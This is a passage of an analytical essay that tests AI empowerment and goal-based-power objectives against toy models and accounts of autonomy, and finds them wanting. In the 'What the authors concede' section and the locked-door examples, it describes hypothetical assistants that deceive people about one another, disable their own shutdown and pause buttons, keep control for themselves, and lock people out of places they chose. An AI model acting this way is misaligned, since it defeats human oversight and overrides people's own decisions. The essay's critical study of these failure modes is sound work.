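A higher β means she chooses more reliably. Adding options gives her more goals but lowers her chance of picking the right option. Setting the derivative of her power to zero gives the best menu size, k ≈ (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). The table uses β = 3 and ζ = 2.

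| Options | Chance she picks the one she wants | Empowerment | Goal-based power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 83% | 2.32 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 69% | 3.32 | 2.25 |
| 19 | 53% | 4.25 | 2.40 |
| 50 | 29% | 5.64 | 2.08 |
| 100 | 17% | 6.64 | 1.51 |

Goal-based power peaks at 19 options, while empowerment keeps rising as options are added. Heitzig and Potham conclude that their assistant wouldn't overwhelm people, but 19 seems a strange limit, because a person choosing from that many options would get the wrong thing almost half the time. If what she wanted was already on a menu of five, adding the other fourteen options would cut her chance of getting it from 83% to 53%, yet her goal-based power would still go up. Raising ζ to 3 would lower the peak to nine or ten options, but the axioms don't require that value.

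The result about confirmation is more convincing. A person wants the robot to do either A or B, and she gives the wrong order 10% of the time. The robot decides in advance how many matching orders it needs before it acts, and starts again if they don't match. With a discount factor of 0.99, her capability for each goal is 0.891 if the robot obeys a single order, 0.964 if it requires two and 0.958 if it requires three. Asking for confirmation once is therefore the best policy. It reduces the chance that the robot does the wrong thing from 10% to about 1.2%, and a second confirmation isn't worth the delay.

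Heitzig and Potham earlier got three orders for the same example, using a version of the formula that didn't discount the time taken by the final, successful round. The example also assumes that the robot considers only her present power. If it also counts her future power, it will ask more often, because she loses the choice once it obeys. This gives the robot a reason to delay even when it has no doubt about what she wants.

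The clearest improvement over empowerment concerns what people know. Suppose a robot can do task A or task B and gives a person two buttons. She wants one of the tasks done, but the robot doesn't know which.

| What the robot does | Empowerment | Goal-based power |
|---|---|---|
| Labels the buttons and commits itself to the labels | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Does A without waiting for her | 0 bits | 0 bits |
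| Decides in secret what each button will do | 1 bit | −1 bit |

Her press determines the outcome whether or not she can read the labels, so empowerment is 1 bit in both cases. But if the buttons are blank, she can only guess, and she gets what she wants half the time. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* generalizes the example. If a person is perfectly rational and thinks the robot might do anything it hasn't ruled out, a robot that fully maximizes its score can do no better than to commit publicly to the plan it would have followed anyway. She can then plan around it, though in practice a complicated plan may be impossible to explain to her.

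Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, found a related fault in measures based only on information. Suppose a person has two possible goals and attains whichever she pursues 90% of the time. Someone then swaps the controls without telling her, so that pursuing one goal produces the other. The outcome still carries 0.9 bits of information about which goal she was pursuing, a quantity they call goal revelation, but she never attains that goal. Her capability for each goal falls from 0.9 to zero. An assistant would notice the problem if it scored her capabilities, but not if it scored only information.

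These results about menus, confirmation and commitment are theorems in toy models, and nobody has tested them with people. Heitzig and Potham ran one small simulation, in which a person on a grid stood behind a locked door and the robot treated every open cell as a goal she might have. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way, as a good helper would. The simulation doesn't show that measuring attainable goals works better than measuring empowerment in bits, because Du and colleagues' empowering assistant also freed a trapped person. The 2026 paper mentions a forthcoming companion paper with scalable methods and empirical validation, but the companion does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

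### Goals that all count the same

Goal-based power, as a measure of autonomy, has the most trouble with neutrality. Take the assistant that raises the woman's chances of reaching the library and the kitchen from 50% to 90% each but lowers her chance of reaching the third room from 50% to 10%. By the new measure, her power rises from −0.42 to 0.70 bits, even if she wants to live in the third room.

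The reliability axiom makes this worse. A person with a 50% chance of attaining each of two goals has −1 bit, while a person who is certain to attain one and can never attain the other has 0 bits. An assistant following the formula would therefore guarantee the first goal and rule out the second rather than leave both at 50%, even though it doesn't know which one the person cares about. That may suit someone who needs to make plans, but someone who cared about the second goal would be unlikely to agree that the assistant had made her more powerful.

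Someone also has to write the list of goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* acknowledges that results can depend on how finely the goals are divided. If "take the bus" becomes four goals, one for each color of bus, painting the buses adds power again. Heitzig and Potham suggest avoiding a separate list by treating every possible state, or every path through the states, as a goal. But this brings back the problem the list was meant to solve. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example, the seven useless switches add nothing to a person's power as long as the list contains only her four possible goals. If every state is a goal, each setting of the switches also counts as a goal, and the robot again has reason to give her the switches instead of what she wants.

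Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also warn that a robot could game the choice of goals, and they don't regard any of the measures they compare as a safe objective on its own.

A further difficulty is that the 2026 definitions allow goals that are compatible with one another, so a person can be measured as having power merely because she is looked after. Suppose the two goals are a clean house and a cooked dinner, and a robot provides both every day whatever the woman does. Both capabilities are 1, so her power is 1 bit, but her empowerment is zero because nothing she does makes any difference. The 2025 paper suggests avoiding this by choosing the goals so that every course of events satisfies exactly one. "Clean house and cooked dinner" would then be a single goal that she always attains, and her power would be 0 bits.

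Goal revelation can help detect the problem in a system people already use. Its minimum value depends on how often people attain the goal they are pursuing and how many goals a typical episode satisfies, wanted or not. In the house with the robot servant, both goals are always satisfied, so the minimum is zero. If people with four equally likely goals attain theirs 90% of the time, and each episode satisfies one goal on average, the minimum is about 1.37 bits out of a possible 2. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using goal revelation to check a deployed system, not as its training reward, because a system trained on this measurement would corrupt it.

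### What the authors concede

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their assistant might deceive people about one another. In the 2025 paper's worked example, two people each decide whether to cooperate or defect, and each has one goal.

| Choices | First person's chance of success | Second person's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 1/3 | 1 |
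| First defects, second cooperates | 1 | 1/3 |
| Both defect | 1/6 | 1/6 |

If each person correctly predicts what the other will do, one cooperates and the other defects. Each does better by cooperating if she expects the other to defect, so a robot that controls their expectations can tell each that the other will defect. Both then cooperate, and each has a 3/4 chance of success. The robot scores this as the better outcome, partly because the way it combines people's power favors whoever has least.

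Heitzig and Potham write that the higher total might justify the manipulation. I don't think it does with respect to autonomy, because both people choose for reasons the robot invented, and procedural accounts such as Dworkin's were meant to exclude that kind of influence. Heitzig and Potham also propose a penalty on the gap between what people expect of each other and what the robot predicts they will do, which would give the robot a reason to share its predictions.

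The assistant might also prevent people from stopping it, especially those most likely to want to. If its help increases a person's power, destroying it would lower her power permanently, while pausing it would lower it only temporarily. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* gives a numerical example in which the robot's help raises her baseline from 90 to 100. The robot generally disables its destroy button unless she is very unlikely to press it, and it leaves the pause button working only if the chance that she will press it at any step is below about one in eleven.

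The same thing happens when the danger is to the person herself. Heitzig and Potham imagine a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill gives her one more option, but taking it would end nearly all her power. If she can otherwise attain about a hundred goals and the robot looks well ahead, it will hand over the pill only if her chance of taking it at any step is below one in a million. Few people would object to withholding a coma pill, but the same reasoning would apply to other irreversible choices that leave her few attainable goals, even if she had considered them carefully.

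In another of their examples, the robot opens a series of boxes, each containing switches that control different parts of the world. Only a minority of the switches have labels a human can read. The robot gives those to the human and keeps the rest, because handing over switches she can't use would delay the next box. She gains power with every box, but the robot gains more.

Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether such effects are bad, since the effects occur only when human power increases by their measure. That defense is weak if the measure is in question. They acknowledge that it probably misses some aspects of power, so they would have the robot favor high-scoring actions without always choosing the highest-scoring one. They also worry that a robot might learn a convenient but inaccurate model of what people can do, and they ask for independent attempts to make the approach fail.

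### A prior over goals and a robot that might fail

One possible remedy for neutrality is to have the assistant learn what a person wants. It would start without knowing her goals, learn about them from what she does, and weight her ability to attain each goal by the probability that she has it. Depending on how fast it learned and forgot, its behavior could range from purely empowering her to inferring her goal and helping with it, as an ordinary assistant does.

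How well this works depends on how confident the robot becomes. In the example with the library and the kitchen, let w be the probability it assigns to the third room. Before the change, every capability is 0.5, so the weighted sum of squares is 0.25. After the change, the sum is 0.81(1 − w) + 0.01w. The robot would leave things as they were only if w were above 0.7. If it compared her chances of success without squaring them, the threshold would be 0.5. The preference for reliability therefore means the robot must be more confident before it acts on what it has learned about her.

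A prior based on what people generally want would remove the switches and the painted buses without requiring anyone's personal data. But most people don't want to live in the third room, so to protect the woman's access to it, the robot would have to infer her own goal, with the risk of error that the goal-agnostic approach was meant to avoid.

Another remedy would give the robot a reason not to let people rely on it too heavily. The robot would plan as though it had some chance of breaking down at each step, and perhaps also some chance of becoming corrupted and trying to minimize people's power.

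This matters for the woman who gives up her bicycle, which lets her reach four places alone, in return for the assistant's lifts to any of 64 places. Without the remedy, goal-based power favors the bargain even more than empowerment did. If the assistant refuses her a lift on a fraction q of days, her power is 6 + 2 log₂(1 − q), which is more than the 2 bits she had with the bicycle as long as the assistant refuses on fewer than three days in four.

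Planning for a breakdown helps because of how Heitzig and Potham add up power over time. In the simplest version of their long-term score for one person, the assistant tries to keep the average of 1/n low, where n is the effective number of goals she can attain, so moments when she can do almost nothing count heavily. With the bicycle, 1/n is always 1/4. With the lifts, it is 1/64 while the assistant works and 1 if it breaks down for good and strands her. The assistant would reject the bargain if it expected her to be stranded for more than about 24% of the future, with nearer times counting more. An assistant that maximized average empowerment would accept the bargain until that share reached two thirds.

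Even so, a robot that expected to be out of order for 5% of that future would still take the bicycle. A builder can prevent this by assuming a higher rate of failure, but the rate then reflects how much dependence the builder will allow rather than how often the robot is likely to break. Planning for breakdowns also doesn't address domination in Pettit's sense, which doesn't depend on how reliable the assistant is.

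## Whether maximizing options keeps people where they do not want to be

Once the woman in the hall with three doors has moved into the third room, where she wants to live, her empowerment and goal-based power are both 0 bits. That is harmless as a description of her situation, but it becomes a problem when an assistant's training rewards a high score, because the assistant can then earn more reward by keeping her out of that room.

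The trouble comes from adding up scores over time. An assistant that learns by trial and error typically maximizes a discounted total,

E(s₀) + γE(s₁) + γ²E(s₂) + …,

where E(sₜ) is the person's empowerment at step t and γ is the discount factor. This total rewards the assistant at every step for the options she has at that step, and never for her using one. If using an option closes off others for good, she scores lower at every step from then on. So the objective favors keeping a person wherever many states are reachable, whether or not she wants any of them.

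### The locked door

Suppose the third door is locked and the assistant has the key. While the woman waits by the door, she can reach the hall, the library and the kitchen in one step, which gives her log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, of empowerment. If the assistant unlocks it, she has 2 bits for one step, then walks through and has 0 bits from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, her total empowerment over time is 1.58/(1 − 0.9), or about 15.8 bits, if the door stays locked and 2 bits if it is unlocked, so an assistant maximizing this total leaves it locked.

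| Discount factor | Total if the door stays locked | Total if the assistant opens it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 2 |
| 0.21 | 2.01 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3.17 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 15.8 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 158.5 | 2 |

Opening the door scores higher than keeping it locked only if the discount factor is below about 0.21, so that anything two steps away counts for less than a twentieth of its value. The result also doesn't depend much on her waiting. If she gave up and settled in the library, the total for keeping the door locked would fall to about 10.6, still far above 2.

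The assistant only has to learn from experience that she tends to walk through this door and that scores are low afterwards; it doesn't need to know what she wants. Suppose she goes through an unlocked door with probability p at each step and otherwise stays in the hall. Leaving the door unlocked is then worth 2/(1 − γ(1 − p)), which at γ = 0.9 is more than locking it is worth only if p is below about 2.9%. The assistant would therefore lock the door on anyone who used it more often than that, including someone who wanted to live on the other side.

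The description of the world is crude because it records only where she is, but adding activities that she could do in any room would raise every score equally and leave the door locked. The assistant would let her in only if the third room offered more choice than the others. At γ = 0.9, the room would need about 1.54 bits of its own, or at least three distinct states, which is roughly as much choice as everything she would give up by entering.

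### The copilot that hovered

Du and colleagues saw something similar with Lunar Lander, a video game that most people find extremely hard. The player uses a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. In the study, a software copilot could change each player's commands. Only one of the copilot's two versions had a stand-in for empowerment in its reward.

Twenty people aged 21 to 49 each practiced for 25 episodes and then played 50 with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. Du and colleagues varied the order of the copilots so that practice wouldn't favor either one. Participants rated statements about each copilot from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

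| Result | With empowerment | Without | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful landings | 33% | 17% | below 0.0001 | not applicable |
| "Made parts of the task easier" | 6.4 | 5.55 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| "I had sufficient control" | 4.7 | 3.6 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| "Often overrode useful controls" | 4.5 | 5.35 | 0.053 | 0.371 |

The corrected figures account for the greater chance of a fluke when asking seven questions. Landings almost doubled, and players noticed the help. But the questions closest to autonomy, about control and being overridden, showed no significant difference after correction. Players' comments suggest this may be because the copilot steadied the craft but left them with less control over the side thrusters, so they had more influence over where the craft ended up but less over how it got there.

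These results depend on giving empowerment a very small weight. Du and colleagues tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots and settled on 0.001. When the weight was too high, the copilot's hovering sometimes prevented the landing. The stand-in for empowerment rewarded variety in the craft's final position, which can presumably vary less on the ground than in the air. The ground is then like the third room, because the pilot wants to end up in the one place that scores badly.

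Du and colleagues didn't report how often the copilot hovered. Their stand-in for empowerment was only loosely related to it, and because the pilot and copilot flew the same craft, it mixed the copilot's control with the pilot's. The hovering therefore doesn't prove anything about the exact formula, but the hall calculation uses that formula and gives the same result. Du and colleagues had hoped that empowerment would help avoid an "overly helpful, but constricting artificial assistant", but a copilot that prevents the pilot from landing is constricting.

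### Children, holidays and expensive meals

Myers and colleagues, who favor empowerment, raise this problem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. They write that perhaps the main risk of maximizing empowerment is that a person's goal may limit her capacity to pursue other goals. Their example is a family deciding to have a child. The family will have far fewer choices of where to go on vacation, but nobody wants an assistant to obstruct the decision for that reason.

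Suppose a couple could choose among 32 vacation destinations before having a child and 4 afterwards. Their empowerment in choosing a vacation falls from 5 bits to 2. Many of these options come back as the child grows up, but an assistant maximizing the couple's empowerment would have to look some eighteen years ahead to count them. Including the child in the description of the world might reverse the result, since parents can influence a great deal about a child's life. That would protect the couple's decision to have a child, but only because someone thought to include the child. The decision would also be protected for the wrong reason, since most people don't have children to gain influence.

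Jacob Cannell conceded more broadly, while discussing *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, that an assistant optimizing purely for a person's empowerment would always choose long-term options over short-term gains, so it would never have her spend money on a nice meal. His remedy is to use learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term. This would allow the meal, but it wouldn't open the third door. The woman wants to live in that room for the rest of her life, so the assistant would base the decision on empowerment, which is zero in the room.

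Cannell also argued that most apparent spending converts one kind of power into another. Money spent on an evening with friends brings social influence, and money spent on a submarine trip brings knowledge and a good story. An expensive meal eaten alone at home is one of the few real losses. This is partly true, but it justifies the evening with friends only if the evening brings some power in return, when enjoying their company is already a good enough reason to go.

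Cannell thought the hovering copilot's game was too short to be a fair test. Cannell is right that landing would be the most empowering choice if the craft could run out of fuel and a pilot who landed safely could carry on a mission for years. But that is because the ground would then offer plenty of options, which the third room does not. Adding a similar limit on supplies doesn't help the woman. Suppose she will starve after two steps in the hall but would be fed in the third room. The locked door is still worth more, at about 3.0 against 2, because a score based only on location gives the third room the same 0 bits as death.

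### Adding a reward for the task

The most obvious fix is to add a task reward, as Du and colleagues did, and weight empowerment by c. In the hall, suppose the assistant also receives a reward of r for every step the woman spends in the third room. Keeping the door locked is then worth 15.8c and opening it is worth 2c + 9r, so the assistant opens it whenever r is more than about 1.54c.

This solves the problem if the weight is right, but someone has to tell the assistant that she wants the third room. Du and colleagues say the task reward covers things that don't depend on the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions. Such a reward gives the assistant no reason to unlock the door.

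In the lander study, the task reward did depend on the goal. The copilot couldn't see the flags and relied on the pilot's last 20 commands, but during training it earned a reward for landing between the flags. Du and colleagues also used successful landings to choose the weight. The study is therefore good evidence that some empowerment improves an assistant whose designers already know what people are trying to do, but much weaker evidence for an assistant guided only by empowerment.

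### Looking further ahead, or less far

A longer horizon fixes a milder version of the problem. Suppose the woman wants to settle in the library, which she can leave whenever she likes, and never uses the third door. With a horizon of one step, the library scores 1 bit. An assistant with a discount factor of 0.9 would score 11 by leaving the library open and 15.8 by locking it, so it would lock the library. With a horizon of two steps, she can reach all four places from the library, so leaving it open scores 20 and the assistant would do that instead.

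This is how Franzmeyer and colleagues stopped the helper from blocking the corridor. The leader could walk back out of the dead end, so a helper that looked far enough ahead gained nothing by keeping it out. The same fix can't work for the third room, because its door closes permanently.

Heitzig and Potham's simulated robot fetched a key and unlocked a door in every training run, with discount factors of 0.99, at which an empowering assistant would certainly lock the third door. But the person in the simulation could presumably walk back through the door, so unlocking it only added places to go. The result therefore doesn't show that an empowering assistant would leave the third door unlocked.

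Making the assistant more short-sighted, with a discount factor below 0.21, opens the third door without requiring any knowledge of what the woman wants. But the assistant then gives up on help that takes time. Suppose the key is three steps away. At a discount factor of 0.2, the extra 0.42 bits she would gain from an open door are worth about 0.003 bits today, and almost any penalty for fetching the key would outweigh that.

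In another scenario from Franzmeyer and colleagues, the leader could get through a door only while the helper stood on a switch. Helpers with short horizons and low discount factors never learned to stand on the switch, so the leader never reached its target. They preferred a long horizon with a high discount factor because it worked in both scenarios. In the hall, however, a high discount factor leads the helper to lock the door.

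Whether a short-sighted assistant lets her leave also depends on when it scores her options. Opening a locked door earns 2 bits because the assistant scores a moment when the door is open and she hasn't yet gone through. If the door is already open, she is about to leave, and the assistant scores only the state after her next move, locking the door leaves her with 1.58 bits and letting her pass leaves her with 0. Even an assistant that looks only one move ahead would therefore lock the door. A designer can avoid this by scoring her options before she moves, but then the assistant ignores what happens to her afterwards, and would hold the door open even if she had mistaken it for the kitchen door.

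### Scoring what she does

Effective empowerment, which Myers and colleagues calculate from people's actual behavior, does somewhat better in the hall. It measures how much actions influence a randomly chosen later state. A visit to the library has little effect ten steps later, while walking through the third door has a permanent one. The measure therefore gives lasting choices some weight that ordinary empowerment doesn't.

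Suppose the woman tries the third door seven times in ten and does each of the other three things one time in ten. She comes straight back from the library or the kitchen, and she tries the third door just as often when it's locked. With a discount factor of 0.9, effective empowerment adds up to about 0.19 bits if the door is open and 0.10 if it's locked, so the assistant opens it. It does so only because the measure includes lasting effects. If the measure counted only one step ahead, locking the door would score higher, by 7.8 to 1.8.

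The result changes as she becomes surer of what she wants, because an action she is almost certain to take carries almost no information.

| How often she tries the third door | Total if open | Total if locked |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 85% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.075 | 0.081 |
| 97% | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Once the chance that she will choose to leave reaches slightly under nine in ten, a locked door gives the assistant more reward than an open one. If she is certain to leave, an open door gives no reward. A locked door also gives no reward while she stands and waits, but it gives some once she starts choosing between the library and the kitchen.

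So an assistant that maximizes effective empowerment opens the door for someone who is undecided about the third room and locks it against someone who has decided to go in. It doesn't need to know anyone's goal, which is what the method's designers wanted, but it fails the people who most clearly want to go in. If it were trained on many residents at once and couldn't tell them apart, it would respond to their average behavior, and whether a decided woman got into her room would depend on how undecided the others were.

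### Scoring goals

With goal-based power, the assistant counts the goals she can attain, but in the hall the counts are the same as before. If being in each of the four places is a possible goal, she can attain four goals with the door open, three with it locked, and one after she has moved into the third room. The long-term score is different. In its simplest version, it penalizes the assistant by 1/n at each step, where n is the number of goals she can attain.

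With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty for the locked door is 1/3 at each step, or 3.33 in total. The penalty for the open door is 1/4 once and then 1 at every later step, or 9.25. The assistant again leaves the door locked, because the formula penalizes a lack of options equally whether a person has lost them or no longer needs them. It would unlock the door only if the discount factor were below about 0.11, compared with 0.21 for empowerment.

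In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham argue that their robot would eventually obey irreversible commands, because a robot that never obeyed them would deprive the person of that choice altogether. But their confirmation example ends once the robot obeys, so the score leaves out the person's lack of options afterwards, which does count in the hall example.

Even so, the argument has some merit. A person's capability for a goal includes goals that she can attain later, so a believable promise to open the door already raises her power while she waits. Suppose the robot can bind itself to open the door at a set time, and each step of waiting reduces her capability by 1%. If the robot's discount factor is 0.9, its best policy is to promise to open the door after about 40 steps, for a total loss of about 2.9, compared with 3.33 for never opening it. But at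 the fortieth step the robot would score better by breaking the promise, so she gets in only if the promise is binding. With a discount factor of 0.99, as in Heitzig and Potham's simulation, the robot's best policy is never to open the door.

The robot would also open the door if it weighted each goal by the probability that she has it. If it expected her to go straight in and had a discount factor of 0.9, it would unlock the door once it estimated about a 49% chance that she wanted the third room. This solves the problem if the robot infers her goals correctly, but the robot is then no longer goal-agnostic.

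### Setting a minimum

The remaining option is to require only that a person's empowerment score stay above some minimum, instead of maximizing it. This fits the idea that empowerment is necessary for autonomy but not identical to it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* mentions a constraint of this kind, in which the robot pursues some other aim but must not let long-term human power decrease over time or fall below its starting level.

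A minimum that applies at every step doesn't help the woman. If she must always have at least 1 bit, the assistant has to keep her out of the third room, no matter how much letting her in would serve its other aim. A minimum of 0 bits would let her in but would protect nobody. The paper also warns that a constraint might be impossible to satisfy. If a fire made the third room the only safe place in the building, every course of action would take her below 1 bit, and the rule would give the assistant no guidance.

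A better minimum compares the result of the assistant's action with the result of doing nothing, much as Krakovna and colleagues did when they penalized side effects. If the third door is already unlocked, the woman can walk through it when the assistant does nothing. The assistant may not lock it, because that would cut her present score from 2 bits to 1.58. This rule stops the assistant from obstructing her, even if it knows nothing about what she wants.

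But it doesn't get the assistant to help. If the door starts locked, doing nothing keeps her at 1.58 bits indefinitely, and opening it leads to 0 bits. A rule that counts later scores therefore forbids the assistant from opening the door, even if she asks. A rule that counts only the options she has before she moves would allow it, because an open door gives her more options. That would make the assistant responsible for which doors are open and her responsible for which one she uses.

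That version answers the objection about the locked door, but the assistant still needs a separate goal, because a minimum only rules out actions. The assistant is free to open the third door but has no reason to find the key for her rather than tidy the library. To choose, it needs either an instruction from her or some idea of what she wants.

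## Whether maximizing options honors choices already made

Suppose the woman in the hall with three doors decides on Monday to live in the third room. She tells her sister, gives up her old flat and plans to move in on Friday. Until Friday she can go everywhere she could go on Sunday, so a measure of her options shows no change. But she has chosen where to live, and most people would expect a helper to take that into account.

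### What a plan does

People govern their lives partly by deciding things ahead of time. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, the philosopher Bratman (2017) explains that a plan settles a practical question, so the person can stop deliberating about it. The plan also raises further questions about means, rules out options that don't fit, and guides her when the time comes to act. Someone who plans to earn a law degree has to work out how to pay for it, and she can turn down a job abroad without reconsidering her whole life. Stanford News (2018) reports Bratman's view that keeping plans consistent, coherent and stable is essential to people's sense of freedom and autonomy.

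On this account, a person governs herself at a given moment only if she acts in line with where she stands at that moment. Governing herself over time also requires each choice to carry on from those before it. Bratman compares this to several people acting together, such as the generations of masons who build a cathedral.

Bratman illustrates the difference between governing oneself at a moment and over time with a young man described by Jean-Paul Sartre, who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. The young man thinks that neither duty outweighs the other. He might decide to stay and later, though nothing has changed, decide to fight. Each decision fits something he values, so he governs himself at both moments. Bratman calls the switch "shuffling" and argues that it reduces the young man's self-governance over time. If he shuffled often enough, he would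 neither look after his mother nor reach the war.

Effective empowerment ranks the two ways of living in the opposite order. Suppose both courses stay open and the young man picks one at random every morning. His choice determines how he spends the day, so it carries 1 bit. If he decides once and keeps to it, his later actions carry 0 bits. Yet a man who picks at random has only a 1 in 64 chance of making the same choice seven mornings in a row. Ordinary empowerment is 1 bit a day in both cases, so it favors neither.

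Bratman doesn't think people must stick to everything they plan. A law student who moves from criminal law to tort law for a good reason keeps her larger plan, and refusing to move would be mere stubbornness. People can also abandon a whole project for a new one. So a helper can honor a person's choice without holding her to it, by treating the question as settled until she has a reason to reopen it.

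### A score with no memory

The woman's decision on Monday doesn't change where she is, what she can do or how the world responds, so her empowerment in the hall is 2 bits both before and after she decides.

Suppose that on Tuesday her assistant has an hour to spare. It can carry her boxes to the third room or unlock a fourth door that leads to a garden. The state records only where she is, so moving the boxes doesn't change her score, while unlocking the door raises it from 2 bits to log₂ 5, or about 2.32. The assistant unlocks the door, as it would have done on Sunday, and her decision has given it no reason to help her carry that decision out.

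A decision can still affect the assistant's forecast of what she will do. An assistant that adds up her options over time will then expect her to have few options for a long stretch after Friday, which was its reason for keeping the third door locked. Her decision therefore either has no effect on the assistant or wrongly counts in favor of keeping the door locked.

Promises raise the same problem. A woman who has promised to look after a friend's dog on Saturday can still go to the beach or the cinema instead. She has three options, or 1.58 bits, just as she would if she had promised nothing. An assistant that finds her a last-minute concert ticket gives her a fourth. Similarly, an assistant could add to a married woman's reachable states by introducing her to new men every week, because the formula can't represent that she has stopped looking.

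### Why certainty scores zero

Effective empowerment is calculated from behavior, so a decision does change it, by lowering it. The following argument is a derivation from the definition in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, not an experimental finding. Mutual information is symmetric, so it can start from uncertainty about the action A instead of the later state S′:

I(A; S′) = H(A) − H(A | S′) ≤ H(A).

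The subtracted term is the uncertainty about her action that remains once the outcome is known. It can't be negative, so the information her actions carry can't exceed the initial uncertainty about them. Ellis and colleagues use the same inequality to design their coding assistant. If the woman is certain to take one action, H(A) is zero and so is her score. Looking further ahead doesn't raise it, because the inequality holds for a state at any later time.

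The table gives her score one step ahead, with every door working, as she makes up her mind.

| Chance she takes the third door | Chance of each alternative | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 2.00 bits |
| 70% | 10% | 1.36 bits |
| 90% | 3.3% | 0.63 bits |
| 97% | 1% | 0.24 bits |
| 100% | 0% | 0 bits |

At 97%, the calculation is −0.97 log₂ 0.97 − 3 × 0.01 log₂ 0.01, which is about 0.04 + 0.20. The doors work equally well in every row, yet she loses almost nine tenths of the maximum by becoming 97% sure. Once she is certain of every step, the assistant earns zero whether it carries her boxes or leaves them in the rain, because nothing it does can raise her score while she stays certain.

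The result depends on whose uncertainty the formula uses. If four residents are each certain of a different place and the assistant can't tell them apart, their actions carry 2 bits. This counts in the measure's favor, because such an assistant has reason to keep every door working, including the one each resident has chosen.

But this protection lasts only while the assistant doesn't know what the woman has decided. If she announces on Monday that she is taking the third room, and the assistant believes her and includes the announcement in the state, her score falls from 2 bits to 0, so she would get more help by keeping her decision to herself.

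The coding assistant that Ellis and colleagues built avoids part of this difficulty. It writes the routine code that remains once a programmer has settled on a design, which helps her carry out her decision. They suggest extending the idea to assistants that act automatically whenever a person's next step is predictable.

A step can be both predictable and important. If a bride is 97% likely to say "I do", the words pass the 80% threshold from the simulations, and an assistant that applied the rule literally would say them for her. Similarly, the woman in the hall may be glad to have her boxes carried but still want to walk through the door herself.

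### Tied to the mast

Some decisions go further and remove options on purpose. Schelling's *The intimate contest for self-command* (1980) opens with Homer's lines about the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. Ulysses must plug his companions' ears with wax and, if he wants to listen himself, have them tie him to the ship. The ropes take away his freedom to steer but let him hear the song and live, which no unbound sailor can do.

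In *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), the social theorist Jon Elster writes that people may bind themselves to guard against passion, a change in their preferences, or inconsistency over time. They may remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay it, or avoid finding out that it exists. Elster grants that such cases are exceptions. Most people would rather have more money, more choice of occupation and more potential marriage partners.

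In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), the economist Thomas Schelling compares two travelers who expect to want to watch the late movie. One therefore books a room with a television, while the other asks for a room without one to avoid watching. Schelling says he would even pay extra to have the set disconnected. An assistant that maximized his options would reconnect it, undoing the choice he had made.

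Whether the same assistant would free Ulysses depends on the danger. Suppose he has four courses to choose from, or 2 bits of empowerment, at each step when he is free to steer, and the crew do whatever gives him the highest total empowerment, with a discount factor of 0.9. If they leave him loose, he has 2 bits for one step and then dies, for a total of 2. If they tie him up, he has nothing for one step and 2 bits at every step afterwards, for a total of 18. So they tie him up, and would do so even if he had forbidden it. If the Sirens merely wasted an afternoon, leaving him loose would give a total of 20, and the crew would refuse to tie him however much he begged. The crew do the right thing in Homer's story, but they ignore his decision in both cases.

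Ulysses is an awkward model for autonomy. Bratman counts his having himself tied to the mast as successful self-management but not as self-governance, since Ulysses isn't governing himself while the Sirens sing. His decision deserves respect, but it achieves something different from making a plan and freely carrying it out.

### When a shorter menu is better

The story of Ulysses suggests that people bind themselves because their preferences will change. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, showed that a person can rationally prefer fewer options even if her preferences stay the same. In their example, she decides in the morning where to eat lunch. She would rather have a vegetarian dish than a hamburger, but she knows that the hamburger will tempt her if the restaurant serves it. She values a menu M by

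U(M) = max over x in M of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in M of v(y).

Here u(x) is what a dish is worth to her if it is the only one available, and v(x) is how tempting it is. At lunch she chooses the dish with the highest u + v, a compromise between what she thinks best and what she craves. Self-control lowers the menu's value to her by the gap in temptation between the dish she eats and the most tempting dish on the menu.

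Suppose, using invented numbers, that the vegetarian dish has u = 10 and v = 0. The hamburger has u = 4, and its v is 3 when the craving is mild and 8 when it is strong.

| Menu | Empowerment | Value, mild craving | Value, strong craving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian dish | 0 bits | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 1 bit | 7 | 4 |
| Hamburger | 0 bits | 4 | 4 |

With a mild craving, she orders the vegetarian dish from the longer menu, but resisting the hamburger reduces that menu's value to her by 3. With a strong craving, she orders the hamburger, and the longer menu is worth no more to her than a menu with only the hamburger. She would choose the vegetarian restaurant in either case, while an assistant maximizing her empowerment would choose the restaurant that serves both dishes.

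In Kreps's model, extra options never make a menu worse. Gul and Pesendorfer instead assume that the value of two menus combined lies between the values of the two, so adding the worse menu's options to the better menu can lower its value.

Earlier economists, beginning with Robert Strotz, explained commitment by supposing that a person's preferences change between morning and lunchtime. On that account, removing the hamburger helps her morning self at the expense of her lunchtime self, and it is hard to say that she is better off overall. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner is plainly better off without the hamburger, because she has no later self who disagrees.

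Watching her eat wouldn't reveal this, because with a mild craving she orders the vegetarian dish whether or not the hamburger is available. An observer might conclude that the hamburger's presence does her no harm. Toussaert (2018) points out in *Eliciting Temptation and Self-Control Through Menu Choices* that people with costs of this kind may restrict their choices even when they expect to resist. An assistant would have to notice which restaurant she chose and respect that choice.

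### Commitments that open options

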